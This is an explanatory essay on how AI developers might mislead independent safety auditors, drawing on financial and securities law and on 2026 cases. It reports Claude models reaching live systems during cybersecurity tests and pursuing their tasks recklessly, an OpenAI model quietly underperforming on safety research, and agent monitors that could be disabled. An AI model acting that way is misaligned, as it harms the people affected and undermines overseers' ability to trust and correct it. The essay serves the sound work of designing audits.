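# Misrepresentation of AI safety claims to independent auditors

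## What does an outside safety audit of an AI developer rest on?

In an AI safety audit, an outside body examines what an AI developer claims about the dangers of its models and about its own precautions. These claims may concern what a model can do, what a safeguard stops, or whether the company followed its own published rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of the most capable systems as third-party verification of these claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Several co-authors work at organisations that would do the auditing, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the paper also gives the most explicit account of what an auditor can and cannot find out.

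An outside safety audit differs from the testing that anyone with an account can do because the auditor has access to non-public information. The auditor relies on the developer to provide that information, which gives the developer an opportunity to mislead. A developer that wants a better verdict than its model deserves can give the auditor a false statement or a misleading record (misrepresentation). It can also arrange the test to make the model look better than it is, which may or may not involve lying (gaming). Either could succeed more easily when more of the audit relies on the developer's word.

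### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The National Law Review describes its four layers of control. Each company is to run internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and keep an internal team to check those controls. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they uncover.

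The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that each company has until the end of the year to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. The auditor has no deadline for finishing any work, so a company would meet the hiring commitment by signing a contract on 31 December.

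The Accord also has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that it creates no new regulatory requirement, though the Accord's text leaves open that laws may follow. An Illinois audit duty, discussed later with other laws, is separate. According to the National Law Review, the Accord lacks penalties, a supervising agency, qualifications for auditors, testing methods and any duty to publish the results. A developer that misled its auditor would therefore face no sanction under the Accord itself, and that developer might be the public's only source for the claim that its model had passed.

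Even the auditor's task is unsettled, because the September text and the December statement describe different jobs. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls operate as intended. Under the December statement, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety".

### Models, rules and companies

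Testing a model means giving it prompts and tasks and grading the results. A safety framework is the set of published rules by which a developer assesses and limits severe risks. A compliance audit checks whether staff followed those rules, for example by running the promised tests and waiting for the results before release. A company audit covers every model the developer runs, including those it uses only in-house, along with its computing hardware, security and decision-making.

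Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the whole company, because an auditor can be correct about the part examined and wrong about the risk. They call this an abstraction error. An auditor might find the flagship product well controlled without examining a riskier internal version, or might approve the security of the public interface while thieves could reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by another route. For weapons safeguards, a model test can show that a filter blocks dangerous requests, but a wider audit is needed to establish that the filter is switched on everywhere the model runs.

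Most existing work evaluates models rather than companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the most active private evaluator on the public record. Its *Updates* (2026) include pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as well as exercises closer to the wording of the Accord. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and in October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. The nearest thing to a company audit is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered only that one family of risks, over one month.

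The rest of the field is small. Brundage and colleagues name Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the specialised private evaluators. They also name two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards withstand attack. Large professional firms have begun to take minor roles. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. *SecureBio*, a short profile of that organisation, says the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte helped SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science develop virology tests for Anthropic, though building a developer's tests is not the same as auditing the developer. SecureBio now does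 both, as it is also reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report. In all these arrangements the developer chooses its examiner, which is a problem of audit design.

### From the developer's test to the auditor's conclusion

When a developer claims that its model's safeguards block help with biological weapons, the evidence starts with the company's own tests of what the model could contribute without those safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's published biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can usually inspect sample questions from these sets, but Epoch AI judged that developers disclose too little about their other kinds of test for a reader to know what the measured performance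 means.

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside reading of the public evidence, agreed that this was probably right. But it noted that most of the case depended on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outside parties a near-final version of the model to examine for other dangers, but it disclosed no such check for chemical and biological risks.

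An audit also covers the developer's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic described protections that combined classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) with human measures. It said that staff vetted the users it exempted from the classifiers, outside contractors watched criminal forums for signs of a breach, and a bounty programme paid people who found ways past the protections. An auditor can attack a classifier directly, but relies on the company to learn whether staff vet exempted users carefully.

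An outside audit depends on the developer to provide the model being tested. Auditors usually reach it through an API, which lets them send requests and receive answers while the model stays on the developer's machines. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models in the middle of an evaluation and, under heavy load, substituted weaker or compressed versions without notice, and that evaluators have limited means of detecting such changes. These changes may not be deliberate, but an auditor who cannot detect them would also be unable to detect a deliberate substitution. The developer also controls the settings, and a filter may be stricter in the test environment than in the product.

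Direct attack on the system is still the most reliable part of an audit. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that CAISI and AISI tested the company's classifiers before and after deployment and found a range of weaknesses, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifiers. A weakness that testers find is real whatever the developer believed. Failure to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, particularly when assessments rarely last more than a few weeks and often last only days, as Brundage and colleagues observe.

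A safeguard claim can depend heavily on the developer's own records, as a case from August 2026 shows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. A single internal setting had disabled both the blocking and the logging of alerts. The lapse covered 133 million chats (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that about 50,000 contractors had used the platforms and that many of the firms supplying them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated bad actor.

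Anthropic discovered the gap only after publishing its previous risk report in February. It then had another model screen all the exchanges. The model flagged 1,197, most of them from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate testing. People read the other 62 and a sample of the test transcripts. They found no clearly malicious use, though a handful could have served a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic still raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", and said that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely.

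Nothing in this account suggests deceit, and the company disclosed the failure itself. An auditor who tested the public product in February would probably have seen the classifiers working, and one who asked for alerts from the contractor platforms would have found none because the system wasn't recording any. If the developer's own staff can miss an unintentional gap for eleven months, an auditor working from the same records has little chance of finding one that is deliberately concealed.

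Auditors often see more than the public does. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy, and Anthropic revised the document during the review. But reading a fuller document does not verify the evidence behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report it examined relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, all of which Anthropic had summarised. METR had seen some of this material through other projects, and it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

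In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR relied on people at the company for all its non-public evidence, which consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A year later the arrangement was much more open. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. The new access is a real gain because chance conversations and the researchers' own searches are harder to stage than a scheduled interview. CNA reported that METR had also asked developers in general to allow private staff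 interviews. Privacy matters because an employee may answer differently when a manager is listening.

The developer can also influence **the published conclusion**. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval, as can METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, which also has employee-level access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms followed a dispute in which, according to a report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

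The right to comment on redactions matters because redactions can remove important findings. When METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, it warned that the public version left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this warning. In the four-company pilot, METR stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. In both cases, METR told readers whether important information was missing. Readers of most evaluations have less information. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators negotiate confidential contracts one by one, and that outsiders rarely see the terms on scope, access or publication.

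### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ so much in what they leave unchecked that Brundage and colleagues propose grading them. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from AAL-1 to AAL-4 and indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The costs below are their loose estimates, made with very high uncertainty, and the last column gives their view in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Feasibility |
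|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of API testing on one system, selected documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, partial view of model internals, decision records, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
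| AAL-3, high | Years of engagement, full access to all models, power to examine anything | That the monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That no one has an entirely new means of evasion or an unknown way to break the cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

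To check the claim about biological weapons, an AAL-1 auditor would attack the filter for a few weeks and then accept the company's written representation, a signed statement by its managers, on matters such as how staff trained the model. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, compare the statistical signature of the tested model with that of the deployed one, and read the records of past incidents. These checks could expose sloppiness or selective use of favourable results, but would probably miss long-running concealment or a second system that nobody mentioned.

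The upper two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are the ones meant to cope with a dishonest developer. According to the paper, an AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, including misrepresentation serious enough to change a reasonable auditor's conclusion ("material" misrepresentation). The paper adds that a very sceptical party would still not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes were very high, because a sufficiently capable deceiver could compromise the monitoring itself. Only AAL-4 is supposed to rule out material deception. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

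Brundage and colleagues also called AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and conceded that it would not count as an audit in some other fields. METR's access at Anthropic has since gone beyond AAL-1 and looks nearer to AAL-2, although nobody seems to have graded it formally. It falls short of the full access that AAL-3 requires because of the ban on architectural details. It is also only one arrangement at one company. The Accord sets no level for the auditors that six companies are to hire by 31 December, so an AAL-1 engagement would satisfy it. Brundage and colleagues say an AAL-1 audit cannot detect "any intentional concealment", among other things.

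## What counts as misleading an auditor?

A developer can mislead an auditor by concealing something intentionally, by answering carelessly, or by giving true answers that omit something important. AI auditing is too new to have a settled definition of misrepresentation, but three older sets of rules deal with similar conduct. Financial auditors work under standards on fraud and error, US health agencies police misconduct in the research they fund, and US securities law punishes people who mislead auditors or investors. These rules were not written for AI, and they differ in places. Together they supply five elements of misrepresentation: a statement or act, a false or misleading impression, materiality, a state of mind and, in some settings, reliance by the auditor.

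### The elements

To mislead an auditor, someone acting for the developer must tell the auditor something or do something that changes what the auditor sees. For example, a manager might sign a written representation that a filter runs on every platform, or an engineer might tighten the filter's settings for the week of the test without telling anyone. *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), a rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, covers both kinds of conduct. It forbids a company's officers and directors to make materially false statements to its auditor or to "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" the auditor. The SEC reads "manipulate" as including trickery, so a similar rule for AI would cover gaming an audit without making a false statement.

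The rule also covers outsiders who act under an officer's direction, such as a customer who sends the auditor a misleading confirmation. It doesn't cover lying to the company's own internal auditors, unless the external auditor uses their work. That exception would matter under the White House Accord, where an internal team checks the controls before the external auditor assesses them.

Silence is harder to classify. Mayer Brown's *US Supreme Court Distinguishes Half-Truths From Pure Omissions* (2024) describes a case in which shareholders complained that Macquarie had not disclosed how much of a subsidiary's storage capacity held one type of fuel oil, whose prospects a new shipping rule had made uncertain. The Court held that the main US rule against securities fraud does not cover pure omissions, only omissions that make something the company did say misleading. In the Court's example,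 a child who has eaten a whole cake makes a pure omission by telling the parents nothing, but tells a half-truth by saying "I had dessert."

An audit leaves less room for pure omissions because the auditor asks questions, and leaving a fact out of an answer can make the answer misleading. A developer can still omit facts that the auditor doesn't think to ask about, such as the existence of a second system. Financial auditing partly closes this gap with written representations. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the fraud standard of the international board that sets auditing rules, has managers confirm that they have disclosed any suspected fraud they know of that affects the accounts. An AI developer could likewise confirm that it has disclosed every system and incident relevant to the claim, which would make the confirmation false if it left one out.

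A statement is misleading if it is literally true but would lead a reasonable auditor to a false conclusion. "The model refused every dangerous request in our final test" is misleading if the final test had five requests and the model had failed a longer one the day before. The US Department of Health and Human Services' research-misconduct rule (HHS 2024) is useful because an AI evaluation is a kind of experiment. The rule defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. It defines falsification as changing or omitting data, or manipulating materials, equipment or processes, so that the record does not accurately represent the research. A record can therefore be falsified even if every number in it is genuine.

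The falsehood must also be material, which in an AI audit means that it could change the conclusion of a reasonable auditor or of someone who relies on the audit. US courts have used stricter and looser versions of this test. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), shareholders complained that a company had reported an investment bank's favourable opinion of a deal but left out unfavourable information from a later letter by the same bank. The appeal court had treated any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important as material. The US Supreme Court found that too loose and required a substantial likelihood that the shareholder would consider the fact important.

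Criminal fraud cases use a different range of standards. *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 wire-fraud case, left open exactly how much a false statement must matter. Farella Braun + Martel's *In Unanimous 'Kousisis' Decision, US Supreme Court Widens Scope for Federal Fraud* notes that lower courts have since asked only whether the statement has a natural tendency to influence the body that receives it. A George Washington Law Review commentary, *Kousisis*, reads the decision more strictly, as requiring a lie that goes to the essence of the bargain. Suppose a developer tells its auditor that nine experts reviewed a weapons test when only six did. The false number has some tendency to influence the auditor, but it may not change a reasonable auditor's conclusion, and it hardly goes to the essence of the engagement.

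Under the IAASB standard, even a trivial fraud is ordinarily material if senior managers committed it, because it casts doubt on the people responsible for the company's controls. This reasoning applies more strongly to an AAL-1 audit, where the auditor takes so much on trust. If a head of safety has altered one unimportant score, the auditor has reason to doubt everything else that person signed.

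State of mind separates fraud from error. Suppose a manager signs a statement that a filter was running when it was off. If the manager knew it was off, the falsehood was intentional. If an engineer had warned that the monitoring was unreliable and the manager signed without checking, that was recklessness, which HHS defines as "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication or falsification. If the manager had no warning but skipped a check any careful person would have made, that was negligence. If the manager checked properly and got a false reading, the statement was an honest error.

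The rules require different degrees of fault. The IAASB standard limits "fraud" to intentional deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage. HHS also counts recklessness, but excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The SEC's rule is the broadest of the three because it uses a negligence standard, covering anyone who "knew or should have known" that the conduct could make the accounts materially misleading. FindLaw's *Representations and conduct in connection with the preparation of required reports*, a copy of the federal code last updated in January 2025, still has that wording.

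The SEC chose a negligence standard even though Congress had written of conduct "for the purpose of" making accounts misleading. The SEC's example was an officer who blocks an audit procedure to hide his own embezzlement. He may not care whether the accounts are misleading, but he should know that the auditor could now miss a serious error. An AI engineer who hid a security lapse to save his job would be in much the same position.

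Several commenters told the SEC that a negligence standard would discourage people from talking to auditors. The SEC replied that it had brought cases over negligent misstatements for years and did not want to punish honest, reasonable mistakes or real debate. But it accepted that some companies might bring senior managers or lawyers into more conversations with auditors. This could be a considerable problem for AI, because staff at Anthropic would probably speak less freely to METR's researchers with a lawyer in the room. A sensible compromise would be to apply the negligence standard to formal written representations and require recklessness or intent for statements made in informal conversation.

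An AI auditor does not have to decide why a record was false. It could report that the record was false and leave the reason to a regulator or court, just as a financial auditor may identify or suspect fraud but does not make a legal finding that it took place.

Reliance means that the auditor believed the false evidence and acted on it. The SEC does not require reliance, so the rule also covers failed attempts. If an auditor notices impossible dates in a test log and discards it, the developer has gained nothing, but an exception for failed attempts would excuse everyone auditors catch in time. Reliance matters more when somebody seeks compensation for a loss, since a lie that nobody believed is unlikely to have caused one.

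### Six kinds of conduct

The conduct that concerns AI auditors falls into six kinds, most of which have a close relative in the older rules.

| Kind of conduct | In an AI audit | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or altered records | A log of a test that nobody ran, or a changed score | Fabrication and falsification (HHS) |
| Selective disclosure | Good results handed over and bad ones held back | Omitting data or results (HHS) |
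| Unrepresentative test subject | A model or setting that differs from the one users get | Manipulating research materials or equipment (HHS) |
| Preparation aimed at the auditor's tests | Training that raises the test score without a matching gain in safety | Manipulating the auditor (SEC), though the fit is loose |
| Obstruction of access | Late records, unavailable staff, refused requests | Influencing an auditor to skip a required procedure (SEC) |
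| Failure to correct | Silence after the developer learns that an earlier answer is false | Influencing an auditor not to withdraw a report (SEC) |

The older rules fit preparation for an audit worst, because much of it is legitimate. A developer should train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and an auditor should find that the training worked. Preparation becomes gaming when the developer works on passing the test instead of reducing the danger, so that the model does well on the auditor's questions but no better than before on similar ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming, which in practice means the developer should not know exactly what the auditor will ask.

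Unlike the other kinds, obstruction is usually visible to the auditor. An auditor who waits three weeks for a record can report the delay. Commenters on the SEC rule suggested adding undue time pressure, late information and unavailable managers to its examples of improper influence, and the SEC agreed that each could qualify, depending on the circumstances. HHS goes further and treats it as evidence of misconduct when a researcher refuses to produce records he claims to have. A similar rule for AI would need an exception for limits agreed in advance, such as those in METR's arrangement with Anthropic. A refusal misleads only when the developer gives a false reason for it or the auditor conceals it from readers of the report.

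### Six cases

If a developer's filter blocks dangerous requests as claimed, but its staff ran out of time and invented the test logs, this is plainly fabrication under the HHS definition, and the truth of the conclusion is no defence. A footnote in the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) seems to point the other way. The Court would not hold a speaker liable for stating an opinion she does not believe if it turns out to be right by accident, partly because a correct statement is unlikely to harm anyone.

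The same judgment treats a false supporting fact differently. If a chief executive says she believes her televisions are the sharpest on the market because they use a patented technology, and they don't use it, she has made a false statement of fact. Invented logs are also false supporting facts. They are material because without them the auditor would have had to run the tests or decline to reach a conclusion. Fraud law does not always require a loss, either. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that a scheme to obtain money by false pretences can be wire fraud even when the victim gets full value. Inventing logs is therefore clearly misleading, but drafters of an AI rule should take care if they borrow from the SEC's ban on manipulation. That ban covers only conduct that could, if successful, make the final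 accounts misleading, so a rule with the same wording could miss a staged test that supports a true claim.

A developer clearly deceives an auditor if it knowingly provides a more cautious version of the model than users will get and describes it as the release version, since the auditor is measuring the model's caution. If the developer explains the difference, it has deceived nobody, although the audit is less useful. Disputed cases depend on when the model changed and what the developer knew. A developer may submit its intended release in good faith, learn from early users that it refuses too many harmless requests, and loosen it a week after the audit. What it told the auditor was true at the time, so any fault lies in not reporting the change. An automatic swap to a weaker model under heavy load is an error unless someone knew of it and let the audit continue.

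Leaving bad results out of **a set presented as complete** is another clear case. If a developer ran ten tests, failed two and hands over the other eight as "all our results", the statement is false and the omission is falsification. Without the word "all", it is a half-truth of the kind the shareholders alleged in *TSC Industries*. Researchers have good reasons to exclude some results, for example when the grading software crashed halfway through. An honest developer lists the excluded runs and gives the reason, so that the auditor can judge whether the exclusions favour the developer.

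Using **the auditor's questions in training** is deception if the developer does it deliberately and doesn't tell the auditor. The auditor chose a few hundred questions to represent the many thousands that users might ask, and they are no longer representative once the model has been trained on them. But the questions may have been on a public website that the developer collected along with millions of others. In that case nobody intended to affect the audit, and people disagree about how hard the developer should have looked for the questions. A developer might also argue that every question was a real attack, so a model that has learned to refuse them is safer. That is true of those particular attacks, and the auditor can use new questions to test whether it is true of others. A large drop in the score would show that the contamination was material, but not that it was intentional.

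A **declared redaction** is not misrepresentation, because the reader knows that something is missing. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing summarised or redacted reports while boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full text. A redaction can still mislead if the stated reason for it is false, or if the remaining text implies a conclusion that the missing passage contradicts. METR's practice of telling readers whether the missing material mattered mostly solves the second problem. The risk is to the public, since an auditor who has read the full text is not misled by the redaction.

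The last case is **an honest error that the developer finds later and does not correct**. The developer was not at fault when it made the original statement, so the dispute is about its later silence. Under the rule on pure omissions, silence alone might not count. But the developer now knows that the auditor's report rests on a false fact, and each time it cites the report it makes a new statement that it knows to be unreliable. In a related rule for research, HHS normally ignores misconduct more than six years old, but not if the researcher has kept citing the falsified work. The SEC rule prohibits misleading an auditor into leaving a report in place, but it requires some action and might not cover a developer that merely kept quiet.

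Securities law offers a respectable argument against a general duty to correct at once, because it does not make companies update everything continuously. According to a court opinion reproduced by Open Casebook, US companies update their reports on prescribed filing dates, and the quarterly reports need not refresh everything in the annual one. This works because investors know the calendar. AI audits have no such calendar, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Putting this in the audit contract would settle much of the dispute over when to correct, but only if the developer also had to tell the auditor that an assumption had failed. It would be reasonable to require faster notice of an answer that was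 wrong from the start than of one that later became outdated, since the auditor never had a sound basis for relying on the wrong answer.

### Deception and optimism

Many of the most important safety claims are judgements, such as "We believe this model would give a novice little help in making a biological weapon." Two honest teams could interpret the same test results differently. The research rules exclude differences of opinion, and the SEC does not penalise people for actively debating an accounting question. But a developer that wants to release its model can use the same protection to defend a convenient belief.

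Financial auditors have long faced this problem and have not solved it. The IAASB standard acknowledges that where accounts depend on estimates, auditors have difficulty telling whether a misstatement comes from fraud or error. It also says that earnings manipulation can begin with small adjustments to assumptions and grow under pressure. A safety team that chooses the more favourable of two defensible readings at each release might gradually come to mislead its auditor in the same way, without ever deciding to deceive anyone.

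*Omnicare* offers the most developed legal answer. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, stated when it sold shares that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it, alleging that drug manufacturers had paid it illegal kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued too. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts about how she formed it that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company may mislead investors if it says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice. It need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved.

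By analogy, an AI developer that calls a risk low without having tested for it has probably misled its auditor, as has one whose own testers concluded the opposite. If one of seven reviewers disagreed, the developer can probably leave that out. The Court also observed that a specific opinion implies a more detailed investigation than a vague one, so "a 2% chance of failure" implies a more thorough assessment than "low risk". It also considered the implied claim to have good grounds stronger when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks, as an AI developer normally does when dealing with its auditor.

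It is hard to decide what a reasonable auditor would assume. The Court looked partly to the customs of the industry, and investors have a fair idea of the legal work that goes into a company's share offering. Nobody has a comparable idea of the work that goes into a claim of "low risk" in AI. For example, Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on a small group of experts. An auditor who expected fifty might feel misled, but one who knew how few qualified people exist might not. There is no agreed number of experts, and no agreed test for when an optimistic interpretation becomes deceptive.

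A duty to state methods and known contrary evidence would narrow the problem considerably. Under *Omnicare*, a company could protect itself by disclosing the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative it was. If a developer had to give its auditor the number of experts, the tests they ran, the results it set aside and the views of those who disagreed, the auditor could weigh the evidence directly, and the developer's sincerity would matter much less. If the developer left out a failed test or a dissenting report, the dispute would be about whether a document existed and who knew of it, which auditors and courts can determine.

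Omnicare objected that such liability would be unpredictable and that companies would stop offering opinions. The Supreme Court disagreed because sellers have strong reasons to talk about what they sell and, as far as it knew, similar rules in ordinary commerce had not stopped them from doing so. The objection is even weaker in an audit, because a developer that declines to give an opinion fails to support its claim. A better objection is that a duty limited to *known* contrary evidence rewards a developer for not looking. The requirement of a reasonable inquiry is meant to prevent that, but the same lack of agreed standards makes it hard for an auditor to fault a developer for skipping a test that nobody else performs.

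Auditors can also detect optimism after the fact. The IAASB standard requires them to compare management's past estimates with what happened, to help identify the risk of fraud in the current year. An AI auditor could do the same with a developer's earlier judgements about what its models could do and how well its safeguards would hold. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look safer than it was and sometimes more dangerous. If nearly all the developer's mistakes made its models look safer, the auditor would have good reason to give its next favourable judgement less weight, though the pattern would not prove deceit.

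## What is known about misleading evidence in AI evaluation so far?

The best-documented cases of misleading evidence about AI safety date from 2026 and involve Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic undercounted its models' break-ins to outside systems and withheld from the public some examples that made its monitoring look weaker. At OpenAI, a model did worse work on safety research without telling the researchers who had assigned the work. Any of these could mislead someone about safety, but none is a proven case of a developer falsifying evidence for a safety auditor.

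That is only weak evidence that developers are honest. An AAL-1 audit cannot detect intentional concealment, and Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments have even less information, because they rely on public information and publicly available products. Readers of such assessments can rarely tell whether someone softened or withheld bad findings, so successful deception would probably not show up in public records. Most of what is known about the 2026 cases comes from the developers themselves, so more is known about companies that look for their own problems and publish them.

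Benchmarks and public rankings are not safety audits. A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of tasks, and a ranking compares models by their scores or by users' votes. The people who run them don't commit to checking a developer's safety claims against its private records, so a developer that inflates its score may mislead customers without deceiving any auditor. But the ways of inflating a score, such as trying several versions in private and publishing only the best result, would also work on a safety test. A developer wants its model to score high on a ranking but may want it to fail a test of dangerous capabilities, so an auditor has to watch for results that understate what a model can do.

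### Anthropic's missing incident

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The company reported three incidents, found by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) corrects the number to four.

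Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The tests included a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

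As far as anyone has shown, the July figure was an honest error, and Anthropic corrected it within six weeks. Anthropic found the error because it had to prepare a file for METR, which suggests that an outside review can improve a developer's records before the review begins. But the episode also shows how easily an auditor could receive an incomplete file. If staff had just forwarded the transcripts from the July search, METR would have seen three incidents and had little reason to suspect a fourth.

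The wider search is reassuring, although Claude was reviewing transcripts of Claude's own behaviour. Finding the four known incidents again shows that the method can detect incidents like those, but it is weaker evidence that the method can detect kinds of misconduct nobody had yet recognised.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from the letter. In its September assessment, it judged that the models' behaviour had been misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.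 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

The misconfiguration was real and explains how the models reached live systems, but not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were live. The letter was therefore a favourable interpretation of ambiguous facts, and whether it was worse than that depends on what its writers knew at the time. It went to legislators, who had no transcripts to compare it with. An auditor with the transcripts could have tested the same claim.

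### What METR could see and the public could not

In its August risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". Constantin notes that the company had rated it "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the new rating on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-level access that METR obtained later, and called their review relatively lightweight.

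Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Because their conclusion depends mainly on limited capabilities, it may not hold for the next model.

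They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic uses automated monitors to read what its AI agents do inside the company. Roughly half of the text that passed through its agent tools reached one of these monitors at some point. A second stage removed false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining transcripts each week. Anthropic acknowledged in the public report that the monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. It described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

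Jurkovic and colleagues had read examples that the public version left out, and these lowered their opinion of the monitoring. Readers of a general admission learn that a weakness exists but not how bad it is. "Simple ways to disable monitoring" could mean an obscure setting that only a few administrators can change or something any agent could do by accident, and a reader would assess the risk quite differently in each case.

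Anthropic gave METR the examples, so none of this deceived the auditor. It is also hard to say that the company deceived the public, since it disclosed that the weaknesses existed and that it was withholding the details. But the public had incomplete evidence, and the missing part was less favourable than the rest. METR's review partly made up for this by telling readers that the missing evidence was less favourable.

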